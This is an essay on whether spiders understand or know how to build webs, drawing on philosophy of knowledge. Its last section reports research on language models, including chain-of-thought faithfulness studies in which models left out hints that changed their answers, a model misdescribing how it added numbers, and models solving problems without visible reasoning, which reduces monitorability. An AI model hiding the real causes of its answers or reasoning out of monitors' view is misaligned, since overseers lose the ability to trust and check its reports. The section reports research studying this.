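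Orb weavers adjust to many unusual conditions, including shortened legs and slack radii, but the experiments that showed this did not test why they adjust. The biologist Hilton Japyassú gave orb weavers something closer to a new problem when he cut threads in their webs so that the silk hung down to where crickets were walking. Some modern spiders normally hunt by hauling up prey on sticky lines, but orb weavers do not. Quanta Magazine reports that all of the orb weavers at least began to reel in a cricket with their front legs, and some pulled one up.

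Orb weavers already reel in silk when they replace a temporary radius, so a heavy, struggling weight on a thread might be enough to trigger the same movement. Every spider started reeling in the cricket, which also fits a shared response better than a series of individual insights. An experimenter could test for understanding by attaching the cricket so that reeling in one thread brings it closer and reeling in another moves it away. A spider that chose the right thread before pulling either would have some grasp of how the cricket's position depends on the silk.

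Understanding should also carry over to other tasks. A woman who knows that the back panel keeps her bookcase from leaning might nail a diagonal board across a wobbly gate. A spider would show the same ability by using a principle of its web elsewhere, perhaps using sticky silk to stop something other than prey from moving. The studies of orb weavers described so far did not test this. If a spider waiting on its web learned where flies arrive and built its next web further in that direction, it would be carrying over a fact about flies, which a single memory trace could provide, rather than a principle about webs.

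Japyassú and Laland report that jumping spiders can apply a problem-solving strategy in a new context. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can act for reasons that apply only in one kind of situation, without the general concepts it would need to use them elsewhere. If so, a spider's failure to transfer a strategy to a new context would show that any understanding it has is narrow, but not that it has none.

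A builder who understands what her work is for should notice when it is useless. The goose that continues the rolling motion after its egg is gone fails this test. A spider that builds a platform for a wasp's cocoon seems to fail as well, though we would not judge a drugged person's understanding this way. Healthy spiders build in closed laboratory boxes that no insect can fly into, but this building is not useless, because researchers often put flies in the webs.

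A fairer experiment would let a spider explore two sites, one behind glass that blocks all flying prey, and see whether it avoids building behind the glass. Moving away after a week without food would be weak evidence of understanding, since a simple rule about hunger could explain it. Avoiding the blocked site from the start would be much better evidence, provided the spider had never gone hungry behind glass and did not simply dislike glass.

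### A spider that may plan

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* offer better evidence of planning than any orb weaver. They have excellent eyesight, hunt other spiders, and find their way without relying on a web. Japyassú and Laland describe how *Portia fimbriata* watches a motionless orb weaver from a distance, then takes a roundabout route, often losing sight of its prey on the way. It arrives near the top of the web, lowers itself on a thread, and grabs the orb weaver at the centre.

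A hunter that wandered until it happened to end up above its prey might look just as clever. To test this, the biologists Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson gave *Portia* a choice of two routes, only one of which led to the prey. The spiders tended to choose the right one, even though they had to move away from the prey and lose sight of it before they could reach either route. Simply moving towards what they could see would not produce this result. The spider seems to use information it gathered before setting off to reach a goal it can no longer see.

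There are simpler explanations than a map. While looking around, *Portia* might trace an unbroken path with its eyes from the prey back towards itself, then head for the near end. Even this is more like planning than anything we know orb weavers do, because *Portia* rules out the bad route without walking it. If it grasps that reaching the prey depends on the path being connected, it may have a small part of the understanding Grimm describes.

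In Dennett's terms, *Portia* might be a Popperian creature, one that tests its options in a model of the world before acting. Dennett says that such creatures need not comprehend the models they use. Clatterbuck asks how, in that case, they choose between options they have not tried in the world. Dennett suggests that, in simple cases, each imagined option immediately feels good or bad, a bit like a smell. A spider might then reject a broken route because it feels wrong, without thinking about why. On this view, planning does not guarantee full comprehension.

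Researchers have also suggested that spiders plan what they build. The Last Word on Nothing's *Are Jumping Spiders Capable of Innovation?* describes a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which jumping spiders had to build their silk nests inside a dome. The spiders waited nearly 19 hours on average before starting, twice as long as spiders in a square box, and then built without stopping until the nest was finished. Wang and colleagues think this is consistent with planning followed by something like insight.

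A long delay is weak evidence of planning. Zschokke's garden cross spiders also explored much further when their support was more complicated, apparently because they took longer to find a workable start. The spiders in the dome could have been testing one attachment point after another, or could just have been slow to settle in a strange place. *Portia*'s behavior is stronger evidence because the experimenters compared a route that worked to one that did not.

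### Are these human standards?

Someone might object that all these tests measure whether spiders understand things the way people do. Scientists have made this mistake before. According to the magazine Asterisk, gibbons seemed unable to use tools because experimenters put the tools on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed to recognise themselves in mirrors because the mirrors were too small.

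The objection works well against some arguments. Derbyshire claims that animals with real insight would create tools and signs to go with it, and that only humans do this. But many animals use tools, as Asterisk points out, and a spider might understand something about silk without having any use for a sign. Derbyshire also argues that a bird could not have one belief about pretending to be injured without a vast network of other beliefs. If that were right, it would be hard to see how small children acquire their first beliefs. Hurley's idea of reasons bound to one situation offers a way to avoid this problem.

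But the gibbon experiments also show how to answer the objection. The experimenters changed the task so that a gibbon could meet the same standard for using a tool. Tests for orb weavers can likewise use silk, vibration and prey instead of words, pictures or hands, while still requiring the animal to respond to the reason why something works. Without that requirement, "understanding" would mean only competence, and the Goulds would have no further conclusion to argue for.

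There is also a good reason to require evidence of understanding beyond successful performance. Asterisk cites Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was reading the faces of his questioners, so his correct answers didn't come from any knowledge of numbers. People often fail to meet this requirement too. Many of us ride bicycles, bake bread and use words correctly without being able to explain, or otherwise show, why what we do works.

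The objection still matters when an animal fails. Gibbons failed because of where the tools were placed, but for a long time their failures were taken to show a limit in the gibbons themselves. Orb weavers have not passed any of these tests, but researchers have barely begun to test them this way. The evidence so far gives us no good reason to say that an orb weaver understands why its web works, and only a modest reason to say that it does not.

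## Whether a spider knows how to build a web

People can know things they do not understand. A child may know that ice floats without knowing why, and most people who know how to whistle could not explain what their lips do to the air. So a spider that does not understand why its web catches flies might still know how to build one. It might also know facts about the web, such as where the last loop is.

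### Skill without inner instructions

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) gave the name "intellectualist legend" to the idea that a skilled builder knows some instructions and applies them. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it, even if he does so too quickly to notice. Knowing how to do something therefore depends on knowing that certain things are so.

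Everyday examples count against this. A witty person can make good jokes without a recipe for them, and people argued well long before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. But Ryle's main objection is that the legend leads to an infinite regress.

Suppose a spider spaces its sticky loops well because it first considers the proposition that each loop should go 3 millimetres inside the last. The spider could do this badly, for example by considering a proposition about frame threads instead. If doing anything well requires first considering a proposition, the spider must consider a second proposition to choose the first one well, a third to choose the second, and so on, so it would never start laying thread. Applying the proposition raises the same problem, because a general rule doesn't specify what to do about a particular sagging thread or crooked radius. Similarly, a soldier can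 accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general because he applies them badly.

The regress argument works against the view that skill requires *consulting* instructions, but less well against the view that skill consists in knowing truths. People often use what they know without consulting it, and then no regress starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, in which someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because she knows that this opens the door, without stopping to think so.

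Ryle's defenders can reply that this misses his target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used "knowing-that" in this argument to mean considering propositions, and bringing in unspoken states of grasping a truth begs the question against him. Others have tried to restart the regress. A driver who automatically checks her blind spot uses the right knowledge at the right moment. This seems intelligent even though she doesn't deliberate, so perhaps using knowledge this way takes know-how. But something also has to trigger know-how at the right moment. If know-how can be triggered without help, it is hard to see why knowledge of a fact cannot.

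Spiders show no sign of consulting instructions, but that is no reason to deny that they know how to build webs.

### The clock and the marksman

Ryle thought know-how was a disposition, a matter of what someone would do in various conditions, rather than the application of instructions. Brittleness is a simple disposition, since brittle glass just shatters when struck, but know-how shows itself in many ways. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill or luck, we check whether he still hits it when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether his shots get closer after a miss, and what advice he gives the man beside him. He can be skilled without passing every test. A boy who has picked up chess by watching knows how to play if he makes legal moves and protests at illegal ones, even if he cannot state any of the rules.

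However, Ryle would not call a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, even though the clock keeps good time and the seal performs its tricks flawlessly. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them," he writes. Someone who applies criteria is ready to notice and correct lapses, and to build on what has worked. Ryle separates skill from habit in the same way. A man walking along a pavement moves his legs by habit, while a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each step and changes the next one accordingly, learning as he goes.

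Orb weavers fall between the clock and the mountaineer. They replace radii that an experimenter cuts away, and they keep the loops evenly spaced when the web sags. The *Micrathena* whose frame collapsed turned back from the slack radii less and less often. *Argiope argentata* got better at starting a web in a flat box. But when *Zygiella* mistakenly stuck a new thread to the previous loop, it carried on at the same speed, with no sign that it had noticed.

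So on this theory, the spider partly knows how to build a web, which may be right. Ryle thought that people can know how to do something in part. But he seems to rely too heavily on learning. A pianist who has played the same piece perfectly for thirty years and no longer improves still knows how to play it. If a spider's first web is as good as its fiftieth, that alone should not count against the spider either.

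### Knowing how as knowing a truth

In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) defend a version of the view that Ryle attacked. They build on their 2001 paper, which argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so. On this view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim.

Their main argument came from language. If Mary knows where her piano is, who called or when to leave, she knows a truth that answers a question. "Mary knows how to swim" has a similar form, so it should also mean that she knows such a truth. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that they had given no reason to take the proposal seriously. Other languages also complicate the argument. Russian has a verb for knowing how, *umetj*, that never introduces a question. Defenders can reply that a Russian sentence with this verb is still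 true in the same conditions as its English translation. Even so, the grammar of "know" seems a poor guide to what goes on in a spider.

The theory also faces an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and says, "That is a way you could swim too." You believe her, and she is right, but you still don't know how to swim. Defenders usually reply that you know the relevant truth but don't think of the method in the *practical* way that knowing how to swim requires. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares this way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the system can already carry out. The comparison suits web-building rather well, since spiders build by combining a small set of leg movements. But it also makes practical thinking look much less like what we ordinarily call thinking.

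In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson add that a skill is a disposition to gain, at the time of acting, the knowledge needed to guide the action. Their examples include cricket batsmen, who face balls travelling at up to 160 kilometres an hour. Good batsmen pick up information about where the ball will go from the movement of the bowler's arm before he releases it. They come to know something new about each ball rather than applying a general formula.

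A spider tapping to find the last loop could fit this description. At each radius, it would come to know that the next attachment goes *here*, without needing words or a general theory of webs. The account is therefore easy to apply to spiders that adjust to sites that are new to them.

The difficulty is whether spiders can know truths at all. Stanley and Williamson quote an argument that if it is obvious that a dog called Pip knows how to catch a Frisbee, it is equally obvious that he knows when to leap. The argument is meant to make us comfortable saying that animals know truths. But by the same reasoning, anyone who doubts that a spider knows where to attach the next thread should also doubt that it knows how to build a web.

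People also say that ants know how to carry food back to the nest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers two ways of handling such cases. One is to say that ants do not know how in the sense that people do. Their behaviour is directed at a goal, like ours, but they may not be able to revise it in response to reasons, so a different kind of state may lie behind it. The other is to loosen the requirements for belief. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, believing something is roughly being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. If a spider can want anything, it could have beliefs in this sense. But Ryle's opponents would then give up most of what made their view sound intellectual, because, as Stalnaker points out, a theory like this treats knowledge and belief as capacities to act.

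### When ability is not enough

We can't avoid these problems by saying that a spider knows how to build a web just because it can. A case described by the philosopher Katherine Hawley shows why. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she taps on the cigarette packet without realising. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the tapping. Susie can therefore reliably annoy Joe without knowing how to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers on all sides accept that ability is not sufficient for know-how.

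A natural explanation is that Susie cannot annoy Joe *intentionally*, at least by the method that works. Many philosophers think knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it intentionally. This would also explain why nobody knows how to digest food, though nearly everybody can.

We don't know whether spiders have intentions, but we can compare a spider with Susie. Susie would go on tapping even if Joe stopped minding, because the effect on Joe doesn't control her tapping. But if an experimenter removes part of the last loop of a web, the spider attaches the next one in a different place, which helps keep the spiral regular. Its movements depend on the features of the web that matter for even spacing. This doesn't prove that the spider has an intention, but it gives us more reason to credit the spider with know-how than we have in Susie's case.

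Whether a spider knows how also depends on the task. The spiders that Reed and colleagues raised without prey built webs and then ignored the flies caught in them. Such a spider may know how to build a web, but it is in Susie's position with regard to catching flies. It reliably does something that traps them, but the trapping doesn't affect how it behaves. Ordinary spiders attack the flies, and some reshape their next web to suit where the flies were, so they have a better claim to know how to catch flies.

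Lacking the means to do something is also different from not knowing how to do it. Stanley and Williamson compare two people who lift weights with the same technique, though one lifts 100 pounds and the other 150. The two are equally skilled, but one is stronger. Silk seems to play the same role for spiders as strength does for the lifters. The spiders that Reed and colleagues confined in tubes seem to have built smaller webs because they lacked silk, so there is no reason to think they knew less.

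### Does the spider know where the last loop lies?

Knowing how to build a web may depend on knowing facts, such as where the last loop lies. The spider feels for that loop when placing the next one, so something in the spider carries information about the loop's position. Is having that information enough for the spider to know where the loop lies?

The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes *animal knowledge* from *reflective knowledge*. He compares beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target *because* of the skill. A skilful shot that one gust blows off course and another blows back on target is accurate and adroit but not apt. In the same way, animal knowledge is a belief that is true because the believer is competent. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have a view of how she came by the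 belief and why she can rely on it.

If the spider has a belief about where the loop is, it will usually have animal knowledge, because the belief will be true thanks to a reliable leg. But the spider could also be right only by luck. For example, a damaged leg might make the loop seem a millimetre too near while a slack thread makes it seem a millimetre too far, so that the errors cancel out. The spider almost certainly has no reflective knowledge, since nothing suggests that it has any view about how reliable its legs are.

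Hilary Kornblith argues that animal knowledge is the central kind. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he treats knowledge as a natural kind, like water or gold. People found out what water is by studying the stuff in lakes and rivers, not by analysing the word "water". Kornblith thinks we should study knowledge the same way, by looking at how scientists use the idea to explain animal behaviour.

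Kornblith argues that they need it because belief alone explains too little. If a bird flies to a tree because it believes there is food there, the belief explains the flight whether or not there is any food. But to explain why birds of this species manage to feed themselves, and why they have the senses and memories they do, we also have to say that their beliefs are mostly true and that this is no accident. Kornblith thinks knowledge is this reliably produced true belief.

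Part of this argument applies to spiders. Orb weavers would not make such even spirals, or catch so many flies, if they were often wrong about where the last loop was. But a reliable signal from the leg would explain this success just as well, whether or not it produced a belief. Kornblith accepts that many states carry information without being beliefs. He holds that beliefs must combine with other beliefs and with desires to produce behaviour. We don't know whether the spider's information about the loop does this or directly guides where it places the next thread.

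### Belief, language and reasons

Donald Davidson would have said that the spider has no beliefs, and so no knowledge of facts, based on his argument in *Rational Animals* (1982).

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp that a belief can be false, and so that how things are can differ from how it takes them to be.
3. Only a creature that communicates in language with others can grasp this difference.
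4. So only a creature with language has beliefs.

Davidson supports the first step with an example of surprise. If you think you have a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you are surprised because you notice that what you believed was false. A spider whose front leg misses a loop attaches the next thread further out, but it could do this without noticing that it was wrong about anything.

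He also asks what exactly an animal's belief would be. Does the spider believe that *the last loop* is there, or *something sticky*, or just *a thread I can reach*? For a person, the answer depends on her other beliefs, such as that loops are parts of webs and that this one came after another. A spider does not seem to have enough other beliefs to determine which description is right.

The first step of Davidson's argument is the weakest. A two-year-old looks for her ball under the sofa because she saw it go there, and it seems natural to say she believes it is there. But children usually don't pass the standard tests for understanding false beliefs until around age four. If Davidson is right, either the two-year-old has the concept of belief long before she can show it or she has no real beliefs at all, and neither option is attractive. Belief may also require only that a creature can be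 mistaken, not that it knows it can be. The worry about content is more serious for spiders, but perhaps it shows only that a spider's beliefs would not match any English sentence very closely.

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom instead hold that knowledge requires the ability to give reasons. Sellars argued in 1956 that when we call a state knowledge, we go beyond describing it and place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and challenge one another to do the same. Brandom, who developed this view, imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is as reliable as a person, but it does not know that anything is red, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that what is red all over cannot also be green. An iron bar also responds reliably to its surroundings when it rusts in the wet, and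 nobody counts that as knowledge.

On this view, the spider's leg makes it a good detector of loops, but the spider knows nothing about them. Brandom allows for knowledge without reasons in special cases. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can reportedly be very accurate without being able to say how they do it, and he thinks they can count as knowing. But a chick-sorter knows what follows from a chick being male, and can take part in arguments about other things. The spider can do neither, so it isn't an exception.

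The parrot is a good argument that reliability alone is not enough for knowledge. It is less clear that the parrot lacks knowledge because it cannot give *reasons*. Its squawk is unconnected to the rest of its behavior, whereas a bird that remembers where it hid some seeds can use that memory in many ways. It might reach the seeds by a new route, or leave them alone while a rival is watching. A memory that can guide so many actions seems more like knowledge than the squawk does, even though the bird cannot give reasons for it.

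This suggests asking whether the spider uses the position of the last loop for anything except placing the next one, rather than whether it can talk. If it also used that position to find its way around a hole, or to decide when it had built enough, Kornblith and Sosa would have a stronger case.

### Does the spider have the rule inside it?

So far, the candidate for what the spider knows has been a fact about one web, and that fact changes every few seconds. The rule for spacing the loops, however, stays the same from loop to loop, and the spider might hold it internally in some form even if it knows no facts at all.

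The philosopher Martin Davies set out three ways to have a rule, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains in detail. *Explicit representation*, the most demanding, requires the system to store a statement of the rule and look it up, as a cook might look up a recipe. *Mere conformity*, the least demanding, requires only that the behaviour fits the rule. *Tacit knowledge* comes between them. The system stores no statement of the rule but contains a structure that corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour.

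W. V. Quine had raised a problem for any such middle category. Many different rules can fit the same behaviour, so if the system states none of them, what could make it true that it follows one rather than another? The two invented spiders in the worked example, one with a plan and one without, illustrate this.

Davies looks at causes. When a set of inputs and outputs shows a common pattern, the system has tacit knowledge of the rule describing that pattern only if one component, which he calls a "causal common factor", is responsible for all of those cases. Gareth Evans, whose work Davies built on, gives the example of a tiny language with ten names and ten verbs, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the hundred sentences separately, while another has learned the twenty words and combines them. They may understand exactly the same sentences, but if an injury destroys one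 component in each speaker's brain, the first loses one sentence and the second loses all ten that contain a particular word.

This test also requires the inputs and outputs to represent or register something, which rules out a dropped ball. Inputs that call for the same treatment must also share some feature inside the system that sends them to the same component.

### Testing the spacing rule

A spider may follow the simple rule "attach the new loop 3 millimetres inside the last one" hundreds of times in one web. It can't have learned each attachment separately, because every web is new, but it could have several mechanisms that each produce the same spacing in different conditions. For example, when *Zosis* turns back while laying the sticky spiral, the leg on the outer side switches between left and right. One mechanism might handle steps measured with the left leg and another those measured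 with the right. The spider would then conform to the general rule without having tacit knowledge of it, though it might have tacit knowledge of two narrower rules.

Experiments give some indirect evidence for a shared mechanism. Spiders with a larger supply of sticky silk put the loops closer together across the web, as if they had changed a single setting. But the silk supply could instead affect many separate mechanisms at once. The cutting experiments show that the last loop is a cue, but they do not show how many components respond to it.

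The common factor is unlikely to be how far the spider's leg can reach, which would place it in the leg rather than the brain. Regrown legs are shorter, but spiders that have them do not leave correspondingly narrower gaps in their webs.

To apply the test properly, researchers would need to record from a spider's neurons while it builds and look for a signal that tracks the distance to the last loop in the same way whichever leg touches it. They would then have to change the component that receives this signal. If the spider has tacit knowledge of the general rule, a change that widens one gap by a millimetre should widen the gaps on other radii by the same amount, in both directions, without affecting the spider's walking or grip. A change that affected only one direction would point to separate mechanisms. Neither the brain atlas of *Uloborus diversus* nor Witt's laser experiments can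 provide this evidence.

Passing the test would also show less than we usually mean by "knowledge". A kitchen scale uses one spring to produce the right reading for every weight. The weights and readings seem to meet Davies's conditions, but it would be strange to say that the scale knows the law of springs. Budding notes that philosophers dispute whether states of this kind should count as knowledge. Such states may lack concepts, and they often operate only in one narrow task.

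Stephen Stich had made a related point in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), that some states carry information and affect what we do but are cut off from our beliefs. Suppose the part of a linguist's brain that processes speech uses a certain rule of grammar, and she believes that if people use this rule, her rival's theory is wrong. She won't conclude that her rival is wrong, because the rule in her brain is not available to her reasoning. She could draw that conclusion at once if she *believed* that people use the rule. We can also normally become conscious of our beliefs, whereas she may have no idea that the rule is there.

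Evans illustrated the same contrast with poison. A rat may come to avoid a food that once made it ill. A man who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but he can also warn his friends or feed it to an enemy. If a spider's spacing rule affects only the spacing of loops, it resembles the rat's aversion more than the man's belief. However, the linguist has beliefs that her rule is cut off from, whereas a spider may have no beliefs.

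The table applies these theories to an orb weaver. A dash means the theory was not designed to answer the question. Brain recordings could change the answer for Davies, and experiments on how spiders use information could help determine the answers for Sosa, Kornblith and Stich. No discovery about a spider's legs or neurons would change the answers for Davidson, Sellars or Brandom, since the spider would still be unable to talk or give reasons.

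| Theory | Does it know how to build a web? | Does it know where the last loop lies? | Does it tacitly know the spacing rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Partly, to the extent that it corrects lapses and improves | – | – |
| Stanley and Williamson | Only if it can know truths, such as where the next thread goes | Needed for know-how if this fact guides building | – |
| Sosa | – | Yes, as animal knowledge, if it has beliefs | – |
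| Kornblith | – | Yes, if the information works as a belief | – |
| Davidson | – | No, because it has no language | – |
| Sellars and Brandom | – | No, because it cannot give reasons | – |
| Davies | – | – | Unknown without evidence of a common cause |
| Stich | – | Not as a belief, if the information serves only to place threads | Possibly, but the rule would not be a belief |

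## Experiments on language models that answer correctly without giving reasons

Tests of an orb weaver's understanding have to rely on its behavior, because it can't explain why it put a thread where it did. With a language model, researchers can ask why it gave an answer and partly check the reply against what happened inside the model.

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one short piece at a time. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the program until it predicts a huge body of writing well. Further training then rewards useful or correct answers. Many recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer and use it as input for what they write next.

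A model may give a correct answer without reasons, give reasons that did not produce its answer, or give good reasons and then fail to act on them. These failures require different experiments, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

### A formula without an explanation

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the post as very casual. Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the answer.

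The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps can be undone *locally*, which means that no two inputs very close together give the same output. The conjecture said that if a map can be undone locally around every input, it can be undone everywhere, so that no two inputs at all share an output. Fable's counterexample turns three numbers, x, y and z, into these three:

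- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check by hand that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A short calculation with derivatives shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map can be undone locally. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

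It is much harder to see how anyone could have found this formula. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant could have contained terms of degree up to 18. All of them except the constant must vanish, which requires 1,329 equations to hold, but the map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

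Mathematicians have since worked out an explanation, which Tao retells. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, which usually has three different roots. Any of the three could have come from the linear expression, so three different pairs of expressions give the same cubic, and the multiplication cannot be undone. But if the pair changes only slightly, the roots also move only slightly, and it is still clear which one belongs to the linear expression. The multiplication can therefore be undone locally, as long as the linear expression never shares a root with the quadratic one.

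The remaining step is to find a collection of such pairs that has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of slice through the possible pairs works, and writing it in coordinates gives Fable's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable. Tao can verify this step by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen take a different approach, using simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

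These reasons explain why the result is true, but they don't show how Fable reached it, since Fable may have found the map by a quite different route. Zschokke's explanation of why an orb web works has the same limit. The bare formula also doesn't show that Fable had no reasons. The work leading to the map may have included a lot of good reasoning that we can't recover from the map itself.

### Solving problems without written steps

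*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, on models that developers had not yet released. Some of the tests required the models to answer mathematics problems without writing down any working.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong mathematics-competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the tests solved problems estimated to take such a student 6 minutes at most.

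A language model carries out a long series of calculations for every piece of text it produces, so there are intermediate steps even when none of them appears in words. It would be a mistake to assume that these steps reproduce a student's 40 minutes of thought, since the model may recognise a type of problem that the student has to work out from scratch, or use a method that no student would.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. They found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in the first, largest stage of training. Some changes to the architecture, the way the network is put together, also improve it. The ability therefore seems to come with general progress, without anyone having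 to train models specifically to leave out their working.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model will nearly always offer an explanation for its answer if someone asks, so Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues are wrong to complain that AI systems in general provide none. It is harder to tell whether the explanation describes how the model got its answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

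To see what had actually happened, the researchers built a more readable copy of parts of the network. The copy replaces the model's hard-to-interpret internal activity with about 30 million *features*, each of which tends to activate for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer, and checked some of these links by suppressing a feature or activating another in its place.

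The model added the numbers along two parallel paths, without carrying. One path roughly estimated the sum, placing it in the nineties. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95, the only number near the estimate that ends in 5.

The explanation therefore misdescribed the model's own calculation, although it is a valid proof that the sum is 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but had to find its own way of adding during training. If so, there is no reason to expect the explanation to match the method, and no need to suppose that the model was lying.

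The last-digit feature was also active outside sums, for example when the model predicted the year a journal volume came out, which requires adding the volume number to the year the journal began. One component thus handles the same step in quite different settings. Nobody has yet shown that a spider reuses its loop-spacing rule in this way.

The method's readable copy leaves out some of what the model does, and the researchers say they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition was one of their clearer cases, and it is an easy task for a small model. Newer models can do much more without written steps, so a later explanation could be wrong about much more.

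*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares models' explanations to confabulation, in which people sincerely give false reasons for what they did. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. People can therefore give a false explanation of their own choice and still understand a great deal about other things.

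### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and could help produce it, so it is more likely to be accurate. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If a model chose C only when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint.

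When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, across six kinds of hint. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so they did not omit it simply because they were short. Many argued for the hinted answer as though the model had reached it from the question alone. Both models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

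These percentages measure how often a model mentions one particular influence that it can use without any working, much as a student can copy a neighbour's answer without writing anything else down. They don't show that three quarters of a model's reasoning is fake, though they are sometimes quoted that way. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR tested hints that a model had to do some work to use, and that work nearly always appeared in the chain of thought.

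A chain of thought is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached it without writing. But this applies to fewer problems as models improve. Earlier models would have had to write out their steps to solve a problem that takes a strong student half an hour, while GPT-6 Astra can solve some such problems without writing any.

Researchers also test written reasoning by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several such experiments. In a 2025 experiment on openly available reasoning models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and cutting half of them hardly hurt performance. A 2024 experiment found that models could use strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory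 at Arizona State University found that replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task.

Kambhampati suspects that the text works a bit like mumbling to jog one's memory, putting the model in a state from which the right answer is easier to retrieve, and that the meaning of the words hardly matters. This explanation fits the experiments with dots well, but it fits the experiments on difficult hints less well, because there the text contained the steps needed to use the hint. The meaning of the words could matter for some tasks and not others, or only in some parts of a long chain of thought.

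A step that doesn't change the answer may still be part of honest reasoning. When a careful accountant adds up a column twice, the second addition changes nothing if the first total was right. To show that a step serves no purpose, an experimenter would need to include cases where the earlier steps contain a mistake and see whether the later step corrects it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the results of an Apple study, in which models' accuracy collapsed on hard puzzles, as products of a training quirk, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. That study tested competence, and a model could solve every puzzle and still describe its method wrongly. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine did agree that findings on small, open models may not carry over to the newest ones.

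Outsiders have trouble checking this because the leading companies no longer publish raw chains of thought. After an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary can explain why the proof works, but it has been reworked too much to be good evidence of how the model found it.

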